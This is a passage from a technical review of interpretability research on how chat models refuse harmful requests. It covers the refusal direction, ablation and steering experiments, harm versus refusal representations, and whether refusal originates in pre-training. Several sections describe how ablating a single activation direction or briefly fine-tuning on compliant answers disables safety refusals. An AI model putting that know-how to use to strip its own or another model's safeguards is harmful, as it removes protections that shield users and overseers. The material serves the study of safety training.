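Some of this loss comes from how the researchers found the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's responses to harmless requests. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was on average 40 per cent smaller when they ablated their direction than when they ablated the difference of means. For Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 52.8 to 51.0 with their direction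 and to 48.7 with the difference of means. The difference of means therefore seems to include something that refusal doesn't need. But accuracy still fell in every model, so refusing a request and correcting a false premise may share some mechanisms.

Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama 3 8B to say that it could not provide instructions for making a bomb, and it repeated the sentence word for word. Ablation had therefore not stopped the model from producing the words of a refusal. They also gave it five requests and asked which it should accept. It accepted the same two and rejected the same three as the unaltered model, though its reasons made little sense. These are single conversations, but they suggest that an ablated model can still tell which requests it is supposed to refuse.

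### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary in the sense that these models mostly stop refusing ordinary harmful requests without it, though refusal may also depend on other things. It is sufficient in the sense that adding it makes a model refuse almost anything, whereas a developer wants a model that refuses harmful requests and answers the rest.

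Steering can't produce that selectivity, because it adds the same vector to every request. In the example with two numbers, the harmful average has a component of 6.4 along the direction and the harmless average has one of 1.4. If the model refuses whenever the component exceeds 4, it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. Steering adds 5 to both components, which become 11.4 and 6.4, so the model refuses both. The model tells the requests apart by the difference between their components, which earlier layers compute from the content of the requests and which adding a constant can't create.

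Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of selectivity in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request that models often decline, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They then steered three chat models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse and half of which it should answer. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model responded correctly to half of each group.

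After steering, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of the benign ones with every direction tested. Across all three models and 11 directions, accuracy stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent, about the same as before steering. Joad and colleagues chose strong settings for this comparison, which push both rates towards 100 per cent, but the two rates also rose together at weaker settings.

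This also explains why injecting features into a base model worked for refusal but recovered little of the gain from training for arithmetic. A correct solution depends on the problem, whereas the same refusal can answer any request, even when refusing is the wrong decision. A single fixed intervention can therefore produce a refusal.

### The last tokens before the response

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from the chat template's marker tokens between the user's request and the response. In nine of the 13 models, it came from the last token before the response, and in the other four, it came from the second-last or fifth-last.

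The model uses that last position to calculate the probabilities of the first response token. This fits well with the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. A harmful request would produce a large component along the refusal direction, which would make "I cannot" a likely opening, and that opening would lead the model to continue refusing.

But this sequence is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested it from start to finish. Qi and colleagues didn't intervene on activations, and Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every token at once. A better test would ablate the direction only at the template tokens, then only after the opening, and compare the results.

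There is some evidence that the template tokens matter. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three chat models harmful requests with and without the template tokens that normally follow a request. They are not the Zhao and colleagues who tested URIAL on MT-Bench.

| Model | Refusals with the closing template tokens (%) | Refusals without them (%) |
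|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

The models refused less often without the template tokens, which suggests that some of the processing behind refusal happens at those tokens. But they still refused most of the requests they had refused before, so the tokens can't be essential to refusal. The drop might also have a more general cause, since post-training taught these models to expect a complete template, and a malformed prompt might weaken many kinds of trained behaviour.

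The format of the expected answer can also affect refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared questions on hazardous subjects in an open format, where the model could answer in its own words, and a restricted one, where it could only choose from a list that left no room for a refusal. Models that often declined a question in the open format almost never declined it in the restricted one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the restricted format also brought activations along the refusal direction close to the level for benign prompts. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was much weaker and came from small samples.

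The subject matter was the same in both formats, so the component along the refusal direction can't measure only how dangerous a subject is. In Llama, it seems to depend partly on whether the model is about to write the kind of reply that could be a refusal. A safety test in the restricted format therefore mostly measures what a model knows and gives little information about what it would decline to explain.

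### Recognising harm and declining

The refusal direction is computed from two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so the difference of means could represent harmfulness, the intention to refuse, or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does.

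Zhao and colleagues separated the two by studying the models' mistakes, when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token. At each position they found the average for harmful requests that the model refused and the average for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average each mistake was closer to:

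score = cos(activation, refused harmful average) − cos(activation, answered harmless average)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means the mistake is closer to the refused harmful requests.

| Mistake | Closer average at the end of the request | Closer average just before the response |
|---|---|---|
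| Harmful request that the model answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2 this second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a difference of means at the end of the request and called it the harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, compared with up to 100 per cent for the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective at this.

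Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different replies. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible replies. For harmless requests, the models normally said "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness produced "No", but steering away from refusal did not.

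The opposite effects are good evidence that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction mostly carries surface signals and may not change the judgement of harm. The task can't settle that, because "No" is also a word used to refuse. Steering away from refusal made the models more likely to say "Certainly" even about harmless requests, and it is very unlikely that they had come to see those requests as more dangerous. If the refusal direction also affected the judgement of harm, its effect on word choice could hide this.

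They fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its activations at the end of those requests stayed almost as close to the average for harmful requests as before. This suggests that the model could still recognise harm, and that the brief training disrupted a later step that leads to refusal.

It's less clear which step the fine-tuning changed. The activations just before the response had hardly moved either, although the model was complying by then. The training may have changed how later processing uses the refusal signal, or averaging cosine similarities over all layers may be too coarse a measure to detect the change. Either way, the result supports a modest version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which a little fine-tuning changes behaviour without erasing the underlying representation.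 However, this evidence comes from training that removes refusal rather than from the original training that created it.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues challenge the idea that a model has only one refusal direction. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative:

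v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

They trained the basis directions so that ablating any direction in the cone would reduce refusal and adding it would cause refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones than smaller ones.

A single mechanism can produce a cone of working directions, as the example with two numbers shows. Suppose the model refuses whenever the two numbers in its activation add up to more than 6. The harmful average (4, 5) adds up to 9, and the harmless average (1, 1) to 2. Ablating the direction (1, 0) turns the harmful average into (0, 5), and ablating (0, 1) turns it into (4, 0), so either ablation stops the refusal. Adding 5 units of either direction to the harmless average gives (6, 1) or (1, 6), so either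 addition causes a refusal. Every direction between these two, including (0.6, 0.8), also works, so this one rule produces a cone of refusal directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues have stronger evidence from a second experiment. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because the layers of a network transform activations in non-linear ways. They observed that ablating one at an early layer can weaken the other at a later one. They therefore searched for directions where ablating one leaves the strength of the others in the activations nearly unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each was a weaker refusal direction than the last, but all worked much better than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together disabled refusal more effectively than ablating the difference of means.

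They interpret this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. It is certainly evidence of several separate contributions to refusal, but these could still be combined in a single decision. In the example, removing one number doesn't change the other, and removing both lowers the total further than removing either one, even though there is only one rule. The search may also have missed some variety, because the researchers trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the help of the difference of means.

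Joad and colleagues compared 11 directions for different types of refusal. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. The safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for incomplete questions or requests beyond the model's abilities. Steering the model along different directions also produced different styles of refusal. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it emphasise that it wasn't human, and the one for incomplete questions made it give short, confused replies.

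The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break an activation down into a small number of recurring features, to see why such different directions had such similar effects on the rate of refusal. A core set of features appeared in many kinds of refusal, and each kind also had specialised features of its own. The moderate similarities between directions fit this account. If every direction were the sum of a shared part and a specialised part of equal length, with all the parts at right angles to one another, any two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

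The ablation results were less consistent. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 81 per cent in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama 3 8B, which supports the idea of a shared core. But on the same test, ablating the main safety direction alone reversed only 14 per cent in Llama 3 8B, the model in which Arditi and colleagues had eliminated nearly all refusals. The 14 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' other finding that safety refusals collapse after they ablate the safety direction. The mix of prompts may explain some of the gap. For now, the steering and feature results support a shared core better than the ablation results do.

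All of this is compatible with the original experiment, which did not rule out other directions. But it changes what "the refusal direction" can mean. The difference-of-means direction is probably a blend of several parts of a more complicated process, and intervening on it is one effective way to interfere with that process.

### A bottleneck in the finished model

The ablation experiment shows that refusal in these chat models passes through a bottleneck. However the model assesses a request, removing one component of its activations usually prevents the refusal. By itself, this result provides little evidence for or against the claims about origin, size or position.

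A small intervention does not imply that training made a small change. Ablation removes only one of the 5,120 dimensions in Qwen 2.5 14B's residual stream, but the model has to compute the component along that direction from the text of the request, and post-training may have altered weights in many layers to make this work. The number of bits needed to describe a direction is also different from the amount of information that training added.

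For position, the source of the direction is suggestive, but ablation at every token can't show when the component matters.

Interventions on chat models cannot show whether post-training built the whole refusal pathway or only connected an existing representation of harm to declining, because ablation would disable refusal in either case. Arditi and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction in base models, in an appendix, and that comparison can address the question.

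The work of Zhao and colleagues raises the possibility that the harmfulness and refusal directions may develop separately during training. Finding a harmfulness direction in a base model would therefore not show that the refusal direction also came from pre-training.

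## Refusal and the refusal direction in base models

### The chat model's direction in its base model

If post-training only connects refusal to an existing representation, the base model should already contain that representation. Arditi and colleagues tested this by comparing four chat models with their base models. They took the refusal direction from each chat model and measured its cosine similarity with both models' activations on 128 harmful and harmless instructions. In the base models, as in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

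The comparison is correlational. It involved no ablation or steering of the base models, so it can't show that the direction affects what they write. The similarity could also come from a representation of harm rather than refusal.

Where the activations were measured makes this more likely. Arditi and colleagues added a newline to the end of each instruction and recorded the activations at that newline. For the chat models, they included the part of the template before the instruction but not the part after it. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a request group mainly by whether the request is harmful, and only a few tokens later by whether the model will refuse. So even a chat model's activations at the newline may mostly reflect whether the request is harmful.

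Suppose that an activation has three numbers. The first tracks harm, the second tracks an intention to decline, and the third tracks everything else. The refusal direction, taken from the template tokens after the request, is (0.6, 0.8, 0), because harmful requests raise both of the first two numbers there. At the newline, neither model has formed an intention to decline. Both have the activation (3, 0, 4) for a harmful request and (0, 0, 4) for a harmless one. For the harmful request, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction is

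(3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 0.36

and for the harmless one it is 0. The base and chat models match perfectly, but only the chat model will go on to refuse.

How well this explains the result depends on how much the refusal direction overlaps with harm. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were almost at right angles. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual chat model. Harmful and harmless requests differed most at the ninth layer, though the difference was small even there. The change in activations that accompanied refusal had a similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at the fourth layer to 81.7 at the eighteenth. In models like these, harm alone would barely change activations along the refusal direction, so a large gap between harmful and harmless instructions would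 need another explanation.

Comparing the harmful requests that a base model refuses with those it answers would be more informative. Both groups are harmful, so whatever separates them is closer to refusal itself. This comparison requires base models that sometimes refuse.

### Base models that refuse

Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models "do not refuse harmful requests", but gave no measurement to support this. They reasoned that a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it is likely to continue a question with another question. This is a sensible expectation for an instruction on its own, which is how they presented instructions to base models. The most likely continuation may well be more questions, with no reply in which a refusal could appear.

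In September 2024, four researchers tested base models in an informal study posted online. They wrote each prompt as a dialogue that the model had to continue as the assistant. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked well with its chat model's template. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they changed the speaker's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. For LLaMA 1 7B, they only labelled the user and the assistant. They left out the introduction that Vicuna, its chat version, normally receives, because the description of a helpful and polite assistant might have influenced the answers.

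The researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests, always took the most probable next token, and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90 per cent. Both groups refused 3 per cent of harmless requests.

In this test, the base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones without being given the opening of a refusal. So they must already have had some link between the content of a request and declining it. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in difficulty or style as well as in harm.

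The exact refusal rate means little, because small changes to the prompt can greatly change how often a base model refuses, as the informal check on Pythia showed. Counting stock phrases also misses refusals that are worded unusually. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt had simple labels for the user and assistant. The claim that base models never refuse is wrong for many models, but it may be true of the same models when they receive a bare instruction.

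The four researchers also intervened on activations, which was not part of the original comparison. Using 32 pairs of instructions, they computed one direction from each base model and another from its chat model, then applied each to the base model. Steering with either direction made the base models refuse more than 88 per cent of harmful requests, but it also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that in these two families, chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that the base model already uses.

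### The exception

LLaMA 1 didn't fit this account. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own direction increased refusals, although many of the new ones were statements that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Ablating it barely changed how often LLaMA 1 refused. In Vicuna, ablation worked with the chat model's direction but not with the base model's.

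LLaMA 1 may have claimed inability because it was imitating someone who can't do much, but the figures for harmless requests count against this. If the three models refused an average of 3 per cent of harmless requests, none of them can have refused much more than 9 or 10 per cent. LLaMA 1 therefore refused harmful requests at least five times as often as harmless ones. It seems to have responded to something about the harmful requests, even if it gave a different reason for declining. However, a helper with limited abilities might also claim inability more often for difficult tasks, and writing malware is harder than listing the benefits of exercise.

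The researchers suggest that the ablation failed because no single direction controls refusal in LLaMA 1. The model may also have a direction for claiming inability, which a comparison of harmful and harmless requests doesn't find. Comparing requests that a person couldn't answer with requests that they could might reveal it. LLaMA 1 was also weaker than the other two models and sometimes just repeated its instructions, so its odd results may reflect a general lack of ability.

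### What the pre-training data contained

LLaMA 1's web text also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after it. The discussion under the September 2024 post was largely about whether these newer models were base models in the ordinary sense.

Newer web text includes conversations that people have copied from chatbots. A model trained to predict this text learns which requests chatbots refuse and what they say when they refuse. If Gemma 2 learned to refuse this way, the claim about origin would still hold, because its post-training would be reusing something from pre-training. But the behaviour would have started in another chatbot's post-training, so the result would no longer show that ordinary human writing teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

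Developers can also add instruction data to pre-training on purpose, as they did for Olmo 3, Qwen2 and earlier Qwen models. Qwen2's pre-training data also included text generated by Qwen models. Such base models have already had some assistant training, and their chat models have had more, so a refusal direction in the base model is weak evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) goes further and deliberately adds refusals to pre-training. Its RefuseWeb dataset consists of generated dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and briefly explains why. For variety, the dialogues replace the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and with roles such as student and teacher. A base model trained on this data should refuse before it receives any post-training. The claim that refusal originates in pre-training would then be true simply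 because the developers had moved refusal training to that stage.

Gemma 2's developers filtered its pre-training data to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe text. Such filtering can make a base model refuse more often without adding any refusals to the data. Suppose the data contains 100 dialogues in which someone asks for help with a crime, and the other person helps in 80 and declines in 20. A model that copies these proportions refuses 20 per cent of the time. If a filter deletes 60 of the 80 dialogues in which the person helped, 20 of the remaining 40 are refusals, and the rate rises to 50 per cent. The model still learns to refuse from ordinary writing, which fits the claim that refusal originates in pre-training, but the developers' choice of data determines how often it refuses.

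One participant in the discussion suggested filtering as the main explanation, then withdrew it because LLaMA 1 also refused. LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that a model can refuse without having seen ChatGPT's output, but not whether it needs chatbot text to develop the mechanism that its chat version will use. Among these older models, participants tested only LLaMA 1 by steering and ablation, and it differs from Gemma 2 in age, size, ability and chat training. Training two otherwise identical models, one with chatbot transcripts in its data and one without, would measure the transcripts' contribution much better.

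### Base directions in chat models

The September 2024 tests mostly applied chat models' directions to base models, while Du and colleagues applied base models' directions to chat models. If chat training only strengthens an existing mechanism, the base model's direction should still control refusal in the chat model.

They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and chose the layer and token position where it worked best. They then tested it on 100 requests of each kind. The table gives the percentage of requests that each chat model refused.

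| Chat model and test | No intervention | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ablation on harmful requests | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ablation on harmful requests | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablation on harmful requests | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steering on harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, steering on harmless requests | 2 | 75 | 9 |
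| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, steering on harmless requests | 3 | 68 | 27 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The results for Llama and Gemma support this, but in Qwen, ablating the base model's direction lowered refusals by 72 points, compared with 81 for the chat model's own direction. That is a successful transfer by most standards, although steering with the same direction was much less effective. The evidence of instruction data in pre-training is also strongest for Qwen, so its base model may have resembled a chat model before post-training.

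The failures in Llama aren't due to a general mismatch between base and chat activations. Du and colleagues also computed a truthfulness direction from the difference between true and false statements, and in Llama 3.1 the base and chat models' directions were very similar. The base model's direction switched the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as the chat model's own. On statements about cities, the two directions scored 0.90 and 0.88, where 1 is a complete switch.

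Factual knowledge also largely survived post-training. The layers and tokens where Llama 3.1 stored facts were almost the same before and after, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 across seven sets of statements. When the researchers copied activations for a fact from the base model into the chat model, the chat model could nearly always use them. Copying from the chat model into the base model often failed. The chat model seems to have kept the base model's representations of facts and added new representations. Refusal seems to differ, because two of the three chat models made little use of the base model's refusal direction.

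### Why the results diverge

Two of the three model families appear in both studies. The contrast is clearest in Gemma 2 9B, where the chat model's direction controlled refusal in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the chat model. These results can both be right, because transfer from chat to base doesn't imply transfer from base to chat.

Suppose again that activations contain only two numbers. The base model refuses when the first is greater than 3. Its average activation is (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so its refusal direction is (1, 0). Chat training adds a new signal in the second number, and the chat model refuses when that number, rather than the first, is greater than 3. Its average activation is (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference of means is (3, 4), which gives the refusal direction (0.6,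 0.8).

| Model | Harmful average | After ablating the base direction | After ablating the chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (4, 1), refuses | (0, 1), answers | (2.1, −1.6), answers |
| Chat model | (4, 5), refuses | (0, 5), refuses | (0.2, −0.1), answers |

The chat model's direction works in both models because the difference of means includes both the old signal and the new one. The base model's direction contains only the old signal, which the chat model no longer uses for refusal. Similarly, steering a harmless request by adding the chat model's difference, (3, 4), to its activation causes a refusal in either model, but adding the base model's difference, (3, 0), does so only in the base model.

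Controlling a base model with a chat model's direction is therefore weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it appears. In the example, the test succeeds even though post-training has moved refusal to an entirely different number. The test does show that the chat model's direction overlaps with something that can affect refusal in the base model, but the amount of overlap matters. The two directions in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while Du and colleagues report a very low similarity for Llama 3.1. If the similarity were close to zero, ablating the chat model's direction would hardly change the old signal.

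Base and chat directions may also represent different things, even when computed in the same way. The chat version of Llama 3.1 refused 98 per cent of harmful requests, so its average activation on harmful requests comes almost entirely from requests it was about to refuse. The base model refused only 21 per cent, so its average comes mostly from requests it was about to answer. Subtracting the average for harmless requests could then give a direction that mainly represents harm rather than refusal. Consistent with this, ablating the base model's direction in the base model reduced refusals only from 21 to 17 per cent. Adding the direction made the base model refuse 59 per cent of harmless requests, but a direction representing harm could also have this effect if the model already had some tendency to decline harmful requests.

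The best directions for Llama 3.1 also came from different token positions, the last before the response in the chat version and the fourth-last in the base model. The base model's template has only the word "Assistant" and a colon after the request, so the fourth-last token is probably at or near the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect harmfulness. The two directions may therefore differ partly because the base model's reflects harm at one position and the chat model's reflects refusal at another. This can't be the whole explanation, because both of Gemma's directions came from the last token at the same layer, and the base model's direction still transferred poorly.

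Du and colleagues also included a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Ablating the base model's direction had no effect on its refusals, but ablating the fine-tuned model's own direction only lowered them from 99 to 79 per cent, so little can be concluded from the base direction's failure. Steering with the base direction made the fine-tuned model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that the official chat model was harder to steer because preference training had reduced its tendency to refuse. Their comparison can't isolate preference training, because the fine-tuned model comes from the separate Tülu 3 project and isn't an earlier stage of Meta's official model.

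### Refusal during pre-training

Researchers can use open models with published checkpoints to study whether a refusal direction forms gradually during pre-training, which they can't learn by comparing a finished base model with a finished chat model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed refusal and moral concepts through the training of Olmo 3 7B.

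Reblitz-Richardson compared activations on moral and neutral text from three datasets and found a three-dimensional subspace for moral concepts. After 1,000 steps of pre-training, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its version at the end of pre-training, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the subspace to a similarity of 0.757 with the base model's version, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely moved it after that.

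The refusal direction behaved very differently. Over 13 checkpoints from late in pre-training, the direction that separates the same two sets of requests in the base model settled into its final form, but its similarity to the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. This is above chance, since 95 per cent of comparisons with random directions of similar variance gave values below 0.070. Noisy estimates do not explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the requests agreed almost perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built the refusal direction almost from scratch, with only a weak precursor in the base model.

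Reblitz-Richardson overstates the difference by comparing the 0.155 for refusal with the 0.999 for moral concepts, because the 0.999 measures stability within pre-training, while the 0.155 compares a base model with a chat model. The corresponding figure for moral concepts is 0.757. Post-training rotated the moral subspace by about 41 degrees, while the base and chat models' refusal directions are about 81 degrees apart. This difference is still large, and it agrees with what Du and colleagues found for truthfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1.

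The chat model's activations also varied very little along its refusal direction, which ranked in the lowest tenth of dimensions by variance. The base model's direction was near the 37th percentile. The base direction had slightly more in common with moral concepts than a random direction would, and the chat direction did not. This fits the suspicion that the contrast in base models largely measures harm, and that post-training adds a new signal in a part of the residual stream that the base model hardly used.

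A new refusal direction could still take its input from an older representation. To test what drives refusal in the chat model, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and swapped increasingly large parts of the moral subspace between the requests in each pair. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgements more. But swapping a single harm direction affected refusals about as much as swapping the whole subspace, and about three quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the subspace. So refusal in Olmo 3 seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and to make little use of the wider moral knowledge from pre-training, but in Llama 3.1 it responded to broader moral content.

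A similarity of 0.155 does not rule out a causal connection. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the chat model's direction in the chat model, but compared the base and chat directions only geometrically. Steering the Olmo 3 base model with both directions, as the September 2024 study did with its models, would show whether either one affects refusal before post-training.

### When a working direction appears

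*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined the stages after pre-training, using the published versions of the much smaller OLMo 2 1B. At each stage, it computed a difference-of-means direction and ablated it on 60 harmful requests. The base model refused little, and ablation made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the requests, and ablation reduced its refusals. Ablation reduced refusals considerably more after preference training and reinforcement learning, although the direction had hardly changed.

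The ablation test first finds a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning, but it couldn't have found one in the base model, because ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't produce. Adding a direction to the base model would be a better test.

Labunets also offers an explanation of why supervised fine-tuning might create a single direction, even without one to build on. When a model trains on the first word of a refusal, the gradient at the last layer pushes the activation by an amount proportional to

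w(refusal word) − Σ p(k) × w(k)

Here w(k) is the vector the model uses to score token k, p(k) is the probability it currently gives that token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same word, the first term is the same for every request, whether it concerns poison or fraud. Many different examples then push activations in roughly the same direction.

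To check this in the finished chat model, Labunets took small training steps on different kinds of response to harmful requests. Training on refusals moved middle-layer activations towards the refusal direction, while training on harmful answers or random English words moved them away. The match with the refusal direction was only moderate, and the exact formula applies to the last layer, so the repeated first word explains only part of the direction.

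If this account is right, training on refusals with varied openings should make refusal less dependent on one direction. Labunets fine-tuned copies of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words from one to 16 across the copies. Labunets then compared the first checkpoint of each copy that refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. As the number of opening words increased, the changes in activations spread over more dimensions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

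Repetitive training data may therefore be part of the reason refusal is concentrated in one direction, which makes a single direction in a chat model weaker evidence that its base model already had a refusal switch. But Labunets started the chemistry experiment from a chat model, which already had a refusal direction. The training may have connected chemistry questions to that direction when the openings were repetitive, and relied less on it when they were varied. Repeating the experiment on a base model that rarely refuses would show whether fine-tuning text alone can produce a single refusal direction.

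## How small a change post-training is, in parameters and in bits

One way to estimate how much post-training has to change a base model to produce refusal is to freeze most of the model, train only the rest, and see how much of the chat model's behaviour this reproduces.

### Changing only the output layer

In a transformer's last step, the output layer multiplies the final vector h by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues froze the rest of a base model and trained only a correction to this matrix:

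scores = (W + ΔW) × h

The researchers adjusted the correction ΔW to minimize the KL divergence between the corrected base model's next-token probabilities and the chat model's on the same text. The frozen layers turn any given text into the same vector h as before, so the correction can change only the probabilities of the next token after that text. Each chosen token then passes through the frozen layers, so a different opening can still lead to better reasoning. The researchers call whatever the correction can learn "superficial knowledge".

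The corrected models were compared with Llama 2's chat versions, the URIAL prompt, and fine-tuning on LIMA's examples. AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests, and ToxiGen mixes neutral prompts with toxic ones.

| Llama 2 version | GSM8K, correct (%) | ToxiGen, toxicity score | AdvBench, harmful answers (%) | TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 0.77 | 66 | 34 |
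| 7B base, URIAL | 4.9 | 0.00 | 7 | 41 |
| 7B base, LIMA | 5.8 | 0.86 | 84 | 42 |
| 7B base, corrected output layer | 14.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 66 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 0.85 | 80 | 23 |
| 13B base, URIAL | 17.7 | 0.00 | 5 | 50 |
| 13B base, LIMA | 11.4 | 0.91 | 82 | 51 |
| 13B base, corrected output layer | 22.6 | 0.00 | 0 | 55 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 0.00 | 0 | 71 |

The corrected models did as well as the chat models on both safety tests. In mathematics, the correction recovered 53 per cent of the 7B chat model's gain and 62 per cent of the 13B model's. On TruthfulQA, it recovered 94 per cent of the gain for the 7B model and 67 per cent for the 13B model. The correction worked less well on Mistral 7B, where it cut harmful answers from 92 to 12 per cent (the chat version gave 6 per cent) and recovered only a quarter of the gain in mathematics.

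When asked for the total cost of three kinds of pastry, the corrected model opened with "To find the total cost" and worked out each subtotal correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. Training an output layer can make an orderly opening more likely, but the frozen layers have to combine the earlier numbers to get the right digit.

The correction brought the KL divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the base and chat models differed most, but not over later tokens.

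Because the other layers were frozen, the corrected model could refuse harmful requests only if h already differed between those requests and the ones it answered. This supports the claim about origin, at least for the ability to tell the two groups apart. But the distinction may have been crude. The researchers trained the correction on 421 other AdvBench requests, along with mathematics problems, ToxiGen prompts and TruthfulQA questions, so the correction could have learned to recognise AdvBench's style. They did not test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

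Chen and colleagues also built a version that takes the base model's highest token scores as input instead of h. They trained it on the 7B models and attached it to the 13B base model, whose harmful answers fell from 80 per cent to zero. They also attached it to a 7B chat model that gave harmful answers in 96 per cent of cases after further fine-tuning, and the rate fell to 8 per cent. The model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU dropped by only one point. However, MMLU is multiple choice, and Epifantsev and colleagues found that models hardly ever refuse in that format, so a stable score is weak evidence that the model still answers harmless requests.

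The output layer is shallow in the sense that it comes last, but it isn't small. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the correction contains about 131 million numbers, or 2 per cent of the model.

### A choice between two responses

In Llama 2, safety came back completely but mathematics did not, which is a reason to consider safety training separately. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, start from a model that can carry out harmful requests, so missing knowledge can't explain a refusal. They propose that safety training teaches such a model the "correct reasoning direction" and a few standard ways to refuse. By "reasoning direction" they mean the choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it, not a direction in the residual stream. They describe this choice as a binary classification task and infer that a small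 part of the network should be enough for it.

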